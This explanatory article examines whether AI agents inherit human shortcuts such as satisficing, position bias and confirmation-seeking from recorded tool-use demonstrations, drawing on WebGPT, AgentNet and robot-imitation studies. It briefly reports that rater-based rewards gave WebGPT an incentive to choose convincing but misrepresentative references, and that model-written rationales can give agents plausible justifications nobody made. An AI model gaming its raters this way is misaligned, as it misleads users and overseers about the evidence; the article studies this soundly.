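# Which human shortcuts AI agents inherit from tool-use demonstrations

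## How agents learn to use tools from people, and what counts as an inherited shortcut

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, a search engine or a command line. Developers often begin by training the model to imitate people. They record workers doing a task with the tools the agent will use, then train the model to predict what the workers did at each step. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the person in it is the demonstrator. Demonstrations also capture the shortcuts people take to save effort, such as settling for the first answer that seems good enough, opening the top search result, or looking for pages that support a hunch. An agent may learn these shortcuts along with the skill, but it is hard to establish that they came from the demonstrations, because a language model can develop the same behavior in several other ways.

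### One question, step by step

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early agent of this kind, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI built to answer questions with a text-only browser. The agent is very old by the standards of 2026, but its design is simple and its builders documented it closely. At each step the model receives an observation, which is a block of text containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of the actions so far. It responds with one action from a short list. It can search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage as a reference, or stop browsing and answer.

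One of the questions they wrote to probe the agent is whether different parts of the tongue detect different tastes. They don't, but many people remember a diagram that suggests they do. A person using this browser might search for "tongue taste map", click the top result, scroll to a paragraph on the diagram's origin, quote it and stop. This sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. After the browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved quotes, and writes its answer from them.

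Shortcuts in this trajectory can appear in the wording of the query, the choice of link and the decision to stop. At each of these points, the agent follows its policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability. Training changes these probabilities. On the results page, a policy might give 0.7 to clicking the top link, 0.2 to clicking the second link and 0.1 to everything else.

### Four stages of training

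In pretraining, the first stage, the model is rewarded for giving high probability to whatever word comes next in very large amounts of text. Most of the agent's reading and writing ability comes from this stage, but its ability to browse does not. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining could not use their browser because it would not know the format of a valid command.

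Behavior cloning, also called imitation learning, supplies the commands. Developers train the model to predict the demonstrator's next action by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the policy predicts the recordings:

L(π) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ)

Here i runs over the demonstrations and t over the steps in each, aᵢₜ is the action the person took, and oᵢₜ is the observation at that step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this loss and note that ordinary language modeling uses it too. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a single trajectory under its statistical name, the negative log-likelihood. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The loss rewards matching the person whether or not the action helped solve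 the task, so a click that led to a good source counts the same as one that wasted five minutes.

Suppose demonstrators open the top result 70 percent of the time, and let p be the policy's probability of doing the same. The average loss at this step is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, so training favors a policy that opens the top result as often as the demonstrators did. An agent that opened the top result only when it was the best one might answer more questions correctly, but its loss would be higher if its clicks differed from the recorded ones.

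Foster and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that training selects from a finite set of policies Π that includes the demonstrator's own policy. Then, with n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's distribution of trajectories and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. This distance is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof does not assume that the demonstrator is skilled, so in this idealized setting the agent learns bad habits at the same rate as good ones. Real agents fall short of this ideal, partly because the demonstrator's policy may not be available to the model. For example, a person remembers the last page, while WebGPT's only memory during its browsing phase is the text summary.

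Training a model to match a demonstrator doesn't always teach it to answer correctly, even when every demonstration is correct. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider questions that have many right answers. A model only has to produce one of them to succeed, but to match the demonstrator it must also learn which right answers that person tends to give, down to spacing and punctuation. They prove that likelihood training can fail to generalize when the rule for correctness comes from a limited class but the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers is arbitrary. They also construct another learning method that does nearly as well as the demonstrator in that setting. Their theory treats a whole answer as a single action, so it doesn't carry over directly to twenty steps of browsing.

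Preference training rewards outputs that people would pick. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the agent or to select among its answers. In WebGPT, when one answer scores a point higher than another, there is roughly a 73 percent chance that a person prefers it. The simplest way to use the scores is to sample several answers, up to 64 in WebGPT, and keep the one with the highest score.

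In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts tasks itself, and actions that led to higher reward become more likely. Developers choose what to reward, often a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. The reward can also be a reward model's score, so RL overlaps with preference training. Nakano and colleagues used such a score and added a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy. This kind of penalty makes cloned habits somewhat harder to unlearn, because the agent is penalized for departing from them.

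Not every agent passes through all four stages. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, describe a shift from early systems that learned browsing by imitation to recent ones that learn it through end-to-end RL. But *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) describes a substantial body of work that still trains web agents by cloning the trajectories of people or other agents. When an agent learns from another agent, it picks up any human habits second-hand, and tracing them would mean examining the older agent's own training.

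### Three shortcuts, and why people take them

Satisficing means accepting the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) describes a decision maker who has to search for options. This person forms an aspiration, a level that an option must reach, and stops at the first option that reaches it. In a more orthodox account, which Simon credits to George Stigler, people search until the cost of one more look equals its expected return. Simon objects that this requires estimates nobody in a complicated situation has, whereas satisficing takes little calculation and works with very incomplete information. The aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce, and Simon allows that in the long run the result might equal the optimal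 choice once the cost of searching is counted.

A person who reads one clear article about the tongue and stops is probably behaving sensibly. But another page might take a person several minutes to read and an agent a few seconds, so an agent that stops where a person would may stop much too early.

Position bias means favoring an option because of its place in a list rather than its content. People in a hurry have a decent reason to start at the top of a results page, because the search engine has already sorted it by estimated relevance. This makes the bias hard to identify, since a searcher who clicks the top link because it is the best one leaves the same recording as a searcher who never looks further down. Shuffling the results separates them, because the careful searcher will click the good page wherever it appears while the biased searcher will still click the top link.

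Confirmation-seeking search means choosing queries, sources or tests that are likely to support the current guess. For example, someone who half-remembers the tongue map diagram might type "which part of the tongue tastes sweet" and get back pages that assume the map is correct. "Is the tongue map a myth" would have been a better test. The habit does harm when the guess is wrong, but a guess also makes a search efficient. Without one there is little to type, and when a person's guesses are mostly right, a query built on the guess will usually reach a useful page fastest.

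### The test for inheritance

A habit counts as inherited only if it appears in the demonstrations and is stronger in an agent trained on them than in a matched agent trained without them. The two agents must otherwise be the same, with the same pretrained model, tools, prompt, step limit and any later training. The habit has to appear in the demonstrations because training can also produce habits the demonstrators didn't have. If the demonstrators read three sources each and the trained agent reads one, cloning may well have caused the early stopping, but the agent did not get it from the people.

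The matched agent is hard to choose in practice. If it has seen no demonstrations, it may be unable to operate the browser, and comparing it with an agent that can would reveal nothing about shortcuts. It is better to give both agents demonstrations of the same questions with the same tools, and to vary only whether the demonstrators took the shortcut. For example, one group of workers might open the top link by habit while another reads the summaries first.

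In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining or from instruction data. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, and repeated every combination with three random seeds to see how much of the difference was due to chance. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Bias patterns grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source. The experiment measured biases in answers to written scenarios, such as estimates that shift toward a number in the question, and the training data contained no recordings of tool use, so it leaves open where an agent's clicking habits come from. It is still good evidence that a comparison without a matched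 model can attribute a bias to the wrong training stage.

### Rival sources of the same habit

Pretraining text is the most obvious other source of an agent's habits. It is full of people reasoning, guessing and searching, and Nakano and colleagues expected GPT-3's biases to influence how WebGPT looked for and combined information. A habit learned from this text is still human in origin, but because it did not come from the demonstrations, cleaning them up would not necessarily remove it.

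Network architecture is another source of shortcuts, and it matters most for position bias. Most language models use causal masking, which means that each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show why this favors the beginning of a text. Later tokens draw on early ones both directly and through the tokens in between, so the early tokens' advantage compounds with every layer. They prove that, as the number of layers grows toward infinity, attention alone would concentrate everything on the first token, whatever the text is about.

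Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, looked for the effect in untrained networks. In a simplified model with only causal masking, a position a fraction x of the way through the text has influence (ln 1/x)^(H−1)/(H−1)! on the final token after H layers. With one layer, the influence is equal everywhere. With two, a token 1 percent of the way in has an influence of 4.6, against 0.7 for a token at the midpoint. Residual connections, which carry each token's own signal past the layers, add a spike at the very end. Chowdhury then measured a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and found the predicted shape, with strong influence at both ends and weak influence in the middle.

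People who memorize a list also tend to recall its beginning and end best. But a network with random weights has learned nothing from anyone, so it cannot have inherited this pattern from people. Resemblance to human behavior is therefore not enough to show that a shortcut was inherited.

It is less clear how much of position bias comes from architecture. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists. A recurrent network that processes text strictly in order strongly favored the first items, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not, which fits the architectural explanation. But the paper links the preference for recent items to the demands of the training data, whereas Chowdhury derives it from residual connections before any training. Both could contribute. These findings also don't directly show how position affects an agent's clicks. Chowdhury measured influence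 inside the network and does not equate it with accuracy at retrieving information, and the top search result usually comes after the question and the instructions, not at the start of the text.

Rewards applied after the demonstrations can teach an agent a habit that no demonstrator had. WebGPT's raters judged answers by their references, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. To an observer, this behavior would look much like confirmation-seeking.

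The prompt also affects how often an agent uses a tool. Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the same 1,000 user requests under different system instructions. It searched the web for 634 requests with its own instructions and 478 with those of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-chat, although its weights hadn't changed. The choice of model made a larger difference, since GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 169 requests with o4-mini's instructions. But if prompts varied in a study, researchers could easily mistake a gap of 156 requests for a habit.

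Finally, the step budget limits how many actions the agent may take before browsing ends. WebGPT's limit was 100 in its evaluations and was set randomly between 20 and 100 during RL. With a limit of five, almost any agent would answer from the first page or two. A short trajectory is evidence of satisficing only if the agent chose to stop while it still had steps left.

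## What recordings of people at work contain

An inherited shortcut has to be present in the demonstrations, so this section looks at the recordings before the agents. AgentNet, a set of recorded desktop tasks from 2025, and the demonstrations used to train WebGPT are both unusually well documented. Neither collection includes a count of how often the workers took shortcuts. But the researchers describe who the workers were, what rules they worked under and how the recordings became training data, which is enough for reasonable guesses about which habits remained in it.

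### WebGPT's contractors

Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations. More than 90% of them answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The contractors worked in a graphical version of the text browser, which gave them nearly the same information and commands as the model had.

The text version of this browser numbered the links on each page, and the command for following a link identified it by that number, so the training data recorded a choice of source as a position on the page. A model could lower its loss a little by learning which numbers were most common, without reading the links. The browser also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results to stop the model copying answers from them, so the top link in a recording may not have been the top link on Bing.

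OpenAI hired 56 contractors, ten through the freelancing site Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. The top five provided about half the data, which included both demonstrations and comparisons for preference training. If the split was similar for the demonstrations alone, each of the five supplied roughly a tenth of the browsing that the agent learned from. One person's habit, such as favoring Wikipedia, could then be mistaken for a general human tendency.

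The conditions favored careful work. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. They completed a paid trial of a few hours, during which the researchers checked their work by hand, and their instructions stressed trustworthy references. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, far longer than most people would spend checking whether the tongue has taste zones, so these recordings probably contain less satisficing than ordinary browsing. Still, a significant minority of the contractors told OpenAI in a survey that the work was repetitive, and people cut corners when they are bored, even if they have plenty of time.

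The same survey, sent to every contractor who had completed at least 32 tasks, asked whether they had found ways to work faster and what these were. They could enter "N/A" if they really couldn't think of anything, which was rare according to Nakano and colleagues. This hints that many of them named a shortcut, but the remark covers several open questions, and somebody who simply wrote "no" would not have needed "N/A". The paper reports the job satisfaction ratings but not the written responses. These might have been of limited use anyway, because only one of the survey's three rounds was about demonstrations, and the other two were about comparing answers.

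The data that OpenAI released with the paper doesn't fill the gap, because its 19,578 comparisons include the quotes and finished answers but not the searches and clicks that led to them. The paper does print one demonstrator's answer, to the question of why some words are considered bad. The answer relies on three quotes from two web pages. One page dates a racist comparison back "hundreds of centuries", which would be tens of thousands of years, and the demonstrator copied the phrase into the answer. Checking the claim against a second source, or thinking about it briefly, might have exposed the mistake. One answer isn't enough to judge how common such lapses were, but the careful conditions clearly didn't prevent all of them.

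### AgentNet's workers and rules

WebGPT's demonstrators mostly looked for information, while the AgentNet dataset covers a much wider range of computer work, including spreadsheets, photo editing and online shopping. To collect it, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, had people install a program on their own computers that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked. The dataset contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu (a version of Linux), with an average of 18.6 steps each.

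Before the final checks, 634 people had contributed, including students, crowdworkers and the staff of four annotation companies. The 294 crowdworkers supplied about four tasks each, while 14 people at one company supplied about 140 each. Workers completed roughly ten tasks an hour, and the annotation cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task.

The workers chose their own tasks, using a list of about 200 popular applications and websites, and could take ideas from YouTube tutorials. People tend to choose tasks they can already do, so the recordings probably contain a lot of practiced routine and not much searching. WebGPT's smaller collection is likely more relevant to questions about trust in search results.

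Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. This rule removes the most extreme early stopping, such as opening one page and declaring the task finished. But it only counts steps, so a worker who takes a sales figure from the first page they find and then spends 17 steps formatting a chart of it would still pass. The rule may even encourage inefficiency, since a worker who knows a quick method has a reason to demonstrate a slower one.

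People in the recordings mostly use the mouse. Clicks make up between 57 and 64 percent of the actions, depending on the operating system, and keyboard combinations about 2 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most effective methods, such as keyboard shortcuts or scripts. When they asked one of their trained agents to reopen a closed browser tab, it sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many more steps. The agent may have learned both methods from people with different levels of skill, but this can't be established without a matched agent for comparison.

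### Keeping the mistakes

Earlier projects had asked for demonstrations with only correct steps. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because a model trained only on correct steps gets no practice at recovering from wrong ones. They then needed a way to train a model on imperfect recordings without teaching it to copy the imperfections.

The pipeline first compresses the recording, which can contain thousands of mouse and keyboard events. Simple rules merge individual key presses into typed text, for example, and a series of small scrolls into one. The software then pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, because at the moment of the click the cursor is already on the button and would reveal the answer. After the person's last action, the software adds a command to terminate, so the agent also learns from the recording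 when to stop.

A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then inspects every step by comparing the screenshots before and after it. If the step looks wrong or redundant, the model explains why, and training ignores the step. The same model writes a reason for each action, which the agent learns to produce along with the action itself. The cloning loss becomes

L(π) = − Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ log π(rᵢₜ, aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ)

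where rᵢₜ is the written reasoning and wᵢₜ is 0 for a flagged step and 1 for any other. A flagged step adds nothing to the loss, but it remains part of the history that the agent sees at later steps. The agent can therefore practice correcting a mistake without practicing the mistake.

Filtering steps by comparing the screenshots before and after them should work well for slips such as opening the wrong menu, but it is much less likely to catch the shortcuts at issue here. Opening the top search result usually brings up a relevant page, so the screenshots look fine. A visit to a second source may well look redundant once the first page has supplied an answer. A filter that flagged such visits would remove the careful behavior from the training data and leave the satisficing in. This is a guess that could be tested by sorting the flagged steps by type.

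### What the processing contributed

Cloning the actions alone worked badly. After training on pairs of screenshots and actions from 27,000 recordings, a model completed 4.4 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks in real desktop applications. (The number of recordings is higher than AgentNet's 22,625 because some of them are not public.) With the same number of recordings, the full recipe brought Qwen2-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, to 18.5 percent. Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a recipe to see how much it matters:

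| Comparison | OSWorld success |
|---|---|
| Short reasoning, then longer reasoning that reflects on errors | 11.5% → 15.3% |
| Training on one level of detail in the reasoning, then on a mixture of three | 13.1% → 18.5% |
| Agent states only its action during the test, then also writes out its thoughts | 16.9% → 18.5% |
| 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, then 27,000 from all three operating systems | 9.8% → 18.5% |

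Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning helps because the agent gets better at correcting itself. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the whole style of reasoning, including the planning, so it can't isolate the benefit of noticing errors. It also doesn't show how much the agent gained from ignoring flagged steps.

Much of the improvement came from text that no demonstrator wrote. The agent that learned from human actions alone could hardly do anything. The more capable one also learned from Claude's explanations of those actions, so any bad habit it has could have come from either the actions or the explanations.

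OpenCUA's best-known result, 45.0 percent, is even weaker evidence about the value of the human recordings. The model that achieved it has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the one in the ablations. It was also trained on more recordings, a great deal of general text and images, and 8,000 trajectories that an agent based on OpenAI's o3 had produced. The test was also different. The model was scored on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of OSWorld with faulty tasks repaired. OpenCUA's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 26.6 and 34.8 percent on that version, with the same limit of 100 steps.

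### Filters that check for success

Many projects keep a recording only if the person reached the goal. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, collected 152,000 recordings of people using Android phones at Meta. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and human annotators reviewed the ones it rejected. The project removed the 5.3 percent that both rejected. When Sun and colleagues put 20,000 recordings from an older dataset, Android in the Wild, through their human check, only 84 percent had reached the goal. An agent trained to imitate that dataset without a filter learns partly from failed attempts.

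Keeping only recordings of successful attempts can raise or lower the share that contain shortcuts, depending on the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take the hasty route in half of their attempts. If haste succeeds 90 percent of the time on easy tasks and care succeeds 80 percent, because careful workers sometimes run out of time, the hasty share of the remaining recordings rises from 50 to 53 percent. If haste succeeds 60 percent of the time on harder tasks and care succeeds 90 percent, the hasty share falls to 40 percent. A success filter therefore gives no general protection against shortcuts. It removes only those that failed on that occasion, and it keeps lucky guesses along with sound methods.

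Pay can have a similar effect while people are still working. A fixed fee per task, unlike the hourly pay used for WebGPT, rewards people for stopping as soon as the reviewer is likely to be satisfied.

### What a recording leaves out

Two people might each look up the tongue map, open the top result, quote a paragraph and stop. One is a biology teacher who already knows the map is wrong and only needs a source, while the other has no idea and takes the first page that comes up. Their recordings would be identical, because nothing in them shows what the teacher knew. This matters a great deal when a model is trained to imitate both.

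The recordings also don't show which options a person considered. A screenshot shows every result on the page but not which ones the person read. AgentNet's original videos preserve the pauses, so a researcher could distinguish somebody who studied the results for 40 seconds from somebody who clicked at once. In the compressed version used for training, both cases become one screenshot paired with one click.

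Developers now routinely use a language model to fill in the missing reasons. Sun and colleagues used Llama 4, and Wang and colleagues used Claude. For AgentNet, the model receives the person's action before it writes the reason, along with a red marker showing the location of any mouse action. If a worker opened the top link out of habit, the model will probably write that the first result looks most relevant. The agent then learns the habit along with a plausible justification, and anyone who later reads the agent's reasoning will find a judgment about relevance that the worker never made.

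### Human recordings in 2026

Human recordings are expensive and slow to collect, and developers have looked for substitutes for some time. In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) called manual collection prohibitively expensive. They first had language models explore software on their own, but the models' biases limited the variety of the resulting trajectories. A program that chose actions at random explored more widely, but its trajectories were noisy, and they still added recordings by human experts.

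A year later, the evidence favored machine-generated data more strongly. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data on an existing agent, UI-TARS 7B, which started at 26.3 percent on OSWorld. Training on the human recordings in AgentNet lowered its score to between 8 and 10 percent, while training on 93,000 trajectories produced by the model Kimi-K2.5 raised it to 45.0 percent. The amount of training explains only part of the gap, since the agent trained on synthetic data had already reached about 27 percent after a similar number of steps.

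This result counts against using AgentNet as a ready-made training set, but it is weak evidence against human demonstrations in general. The synthetic trajectories were longer and concentrated on the kinds of office software that dominate OSWorld, and some of them started from OSWorld's own setup files. Jung and colleagues attribute AgentNet's result partly to noisy annotation and to most of its tasks involving a single application. They tested neither explanation, and the second is hard to accept because 74 percent of the synthetic trajectories they profiled also stay within one application. Wang and colleagues got large improvements from AgentNet with their own training recipe.

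Other developers still use recordings of people. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), many systems begin with behavior cloning on human or scripted trajectories and continue with RL. Tencent's agent, described in *UI-Mate* (2026), learns from both filtered agent trajectories and human recordings before its RL stage. Its developers included human recordings because automated collection favors tasks that agents can already do. They repair faulty screenshots and have a teacher model write the reasoning, but they leave the parameters of the person's actions unchanged, so any habit in the person's clicks remains after cleaning.

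In August 2026 this agent completed 77.0 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 78.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenCUA's 45.0 percent, a record for open models in 2025, is now far below what agents can do.

Tencent also gives the finished agent a recording as guidance for a task. On ten very long tasks, mostly in game development, human recordings raised the average score from 76.8 to 81.2 percent and cut the average number of steps from 304 to 253. An agent could pick up a human habit this way without any training, although Tencent taught its agent to trust the live screen over the recording.

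Several recent projects rely much less on people. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a teacher agent performs the tasks and a judge selects the trajectories worth learning from. *SoftwareGym* (2026) has models build the practice software too, with minimal human input. Training an agent on trajectories from this software raised the share of OSWorld tasks it solved at least once in three attempts from 41 to 57 percent. But a survey of data sources in *CUA-Master* (November 2026) still lists recordings of real users as one of the main lines of work.

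The developers of all these systems chose to describe them. The companies with the most capable agents kept their training data secret, which is partly why Wang and colleagues built OpenCUA, so the systems described here may not be typical of the leading ones.

Synthetic data may also pass on human habits. Jung and colleagues' trajectories came from Kimi-K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot also collected nearly 24,000 Ubuntu recordings for OpenCUA and released only about 5,000 of them. If it used the rest to train Kimi, then the trajectories that outperformed AgentNet derive partly from the same pool of human recordings.

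## How imitation copies some habits and averages out others

An agent learns from recordings of dozens or hundreds of people who work in different ways. Some open the top search result without reading the others, some compare the summaries first, and occasionally someone clicks the wrong button. Behavior cloning fits one policy to all the recordings. The policy reproduces each habit about as often as it appears in them, but the way developers sample actions from the policy can make common habits dominant and rare ones disappear. Imitation also goes wrong when the demonstrator knew something that the agent cannot see.

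### A perfect clone is an average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them. They consider k demonstrators, any of whom is equally likely to have supplied a given example. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that demonstrator i takes action y in situation x. With unlimited data, the policy with the lowest cloning loss is the average of the demonstrators:

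f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

The paper's first proposition is that if each action earns some reward, a perfect clone never does better than its best demonstrator. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the clone's expected reward is exactly the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards. That average can't exceed the highest of them, and it can't fall below the lowest, so the clone also never does worse than its worst demonstrator.

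If 60 percent of demonstrators open the first search result without reading the listing, the clone does the same on its first click 60 percent of the time. This would be true even if no single demonstrator behaved that way, because six in ten always did it and the other four never did.

An agent also sees its own earlier actions, which makes its habits more consistent than if it made each choice independently. For example, two demonstrators, Ana and Ben, might supply equal amounts of data. If Ana opens the top search result without reading the summaries 90 percent of the time and Ben does so 30 percent of the time, the clone does it on its first search 60 percent of the time. When it does, that action is three times as likely to match Ana's recordings as Ben's, and the probability of doing it again on the next search rises to 75 percent. If it reads the summaries instead, the probability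 falls to 37.5 percent. The clone therefore produces some mostly hasty trajectories and some mostly careful ones, as the two people did.

People who record more demonstrations influence the average more, so a habit that WebGPT's five busiest contractors shared could affect it as much as the practice of the other 51.

### Low temperature works like a vote

Sampling temperature changes these proportions after training. At temperature T, the agent's probability of taking action a becomes

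p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 does not change the learned probabilities. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 60–40 split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69 percent to 31. At 0.2, it raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent becomes nearly certain to take the most likely action. The table applies the formula to four invented groups of demonstrators.

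| What the demonstrators do | Action counted | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% open the first result unread, 40% read the summaries and open the second | First result, unread | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% act well, 30% make three different errors (10% each) | Good action | 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 70% act well, 30% all make the same error | Good action | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 40% open the first result unread, 30% open the second and 30% the third after reading | First result, unread | 40% | 47% | 68% |

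At low temperature, the agent mostly picks whichever action was most common among the demonstrators. Errors that few people make drop out, and they drop out faster when they differ from one another. If most people take a shortcut, the agent takes it even more often than they did. The last row of the table is the most worrying for search agents. Most of those demonstrators are careful but disagree about which page is best, while the hasty ones all click in the same place. The agent learns the shortcut because it is the most common single choice, even though most demonstrators didn't take it.

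Comparing an agent's clicks with its demonstrators' clicks therefore requires knowing the sampling temperature. In the first row, sampling alone produces a gap of 28 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of pretraining or later rewards.

Zhang and colleagues prove when the vote helps. The agent beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always taking the clone's most likely action earns more than that demonstrator does. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one above, but both lead to the same action as T approaches zero.) They give two examples that meet this condition, a single expert who sometimes acts at random and a group of specialists who each act well in one area and at random elsewhere. The errors in both examples are scattered, but people's shortcuts mostly coincide because people take them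 for the same reasons and the top link is in the same place for everybody.

### Chess players up to 1000, 1300 and 1500

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a written game record, without being given a board or the rules. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

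At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had imitated. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450.) The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it imitated.

For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. This fits the idea that a lower temperature mainly removes occasional blunders.

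Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest group lacked variety. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They measured the variety of moves in common positions and, as they expected, found the least in the games of players rated up to 1500. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they compared only three datasets and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

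The result applies to a browsing agent only where the most common action is also a good one. This will often be true of easy steps, such as dismissing a cookie notice. On a results page, it depends on the search engine and on how many demonstrators read past the top link.

### Knowledge that stays in the demonstrator's head

Voting doesn't help when every demonstrator acts correctly for a reason the agent can't see. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) illustrates this with a puzzle in which one door hides treasure that adds 10 points and another hides a tiger that subtracts 100. Anyone unsure can listen at the doors first, which subtracts 1 point. The expert already knows where the treasure is and opens that door at once. Over many recordings, the expert opens each door about half the time and never listens. An agent that copies this behavior exactly loses 45 points on average,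 while an agent that listens first gains about 9.

The clone is again an average, this time over what the demonstrator might have known. If o is what the agent observes and r is the demonstrator's hidden knowledge, the best possible imitation is

π(a|o) = Σᵣ P(r|o) π_E(a|o, r)

where π_E is the expert's policy. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that learn from a teacher with extra information. More recordings don't close the gap, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise. Low temperature doesn't close it either, since an agent that always opens the left door is still wrong half the time. The recordings disagree about which door to open, so the clone learns to guess. They agree about not listening, so it copies that perfectly.

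Something similar can happen in web search. If many demonstrators already know the answers to their questions, like the biology teacher looking up the tongue map, the agent learns to stop after one page but lacks the knowledge that made stopping safe for them.

An agent trained to imitate experts may treat its own guess as evidence. If the recorded experts knew where the treasure was, their choice of the left door is strong evidence that it is there, so a model trained on the recordings will predict treasure behind the left door even after picking that door at random. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors self-delusions. In a similar example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), an expert stock trader made only trades that were going to pay off, so the simulated trader predicts a profit from any trade it makes. A search agent could likewise guess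 a name in one query and, a step later, treat it as a name that somebody knew.

### Robots that learned not to look

The cleanest test of hidden knowledge comes from robotics. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, November 2026) reports experiments with π0.5, a pretrained model that controls robot arms. The robot had to pick up a block that started outside its view, using the nearer of its two arms, and put it down elsewhere. Human operators demonstrated the task by remote control in three ways. The team fine-tuned a policy on each set of recordings and ran each policy 30 times.

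| How the operators worked | Correct arm | Block moved successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

Choosing an arm at random would be right half the time, so the policies trained by operators who already knew the location had learned nothing useful about which arm to use. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between 53 and 100 percent runs from 27 to 64 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even policies that always chose the right arm sometimes failed, so looking first didn't solve the whole task.

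This comes close to a proper test of inheritance. The robot, the pretrained model and the task stayed the same, but some policies learned from people who looked at the block and others from people who skipped that step. The policy trained on looking chose the correct arm 30 times out of 30. It couldn't have done that without information about the block, so it must have learned to look.

The middle row matters most for agents that use a browser. Giving demonstrators nearly the same view as the agent, as WebGPT did, prevents the problem in the top row, but it doesn't address what demonstrators knew before the task began. The operators in the middle row also had the robot's view, and the policy trained on their demonstrations still did little better than a coin toss.

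### Detours survive, jolts partly fade

The team also measured how much wasted movement a policy copies. Remote-controlled robots respond with a delay, and operators often overshoot, wait and correct themselves. The researchers trained four policies, each on 100 demonstrations of a task in which one arm and then the other moves a block. The share of demonstrations with pauses and detours was 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent. Demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33 percent longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes.

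| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
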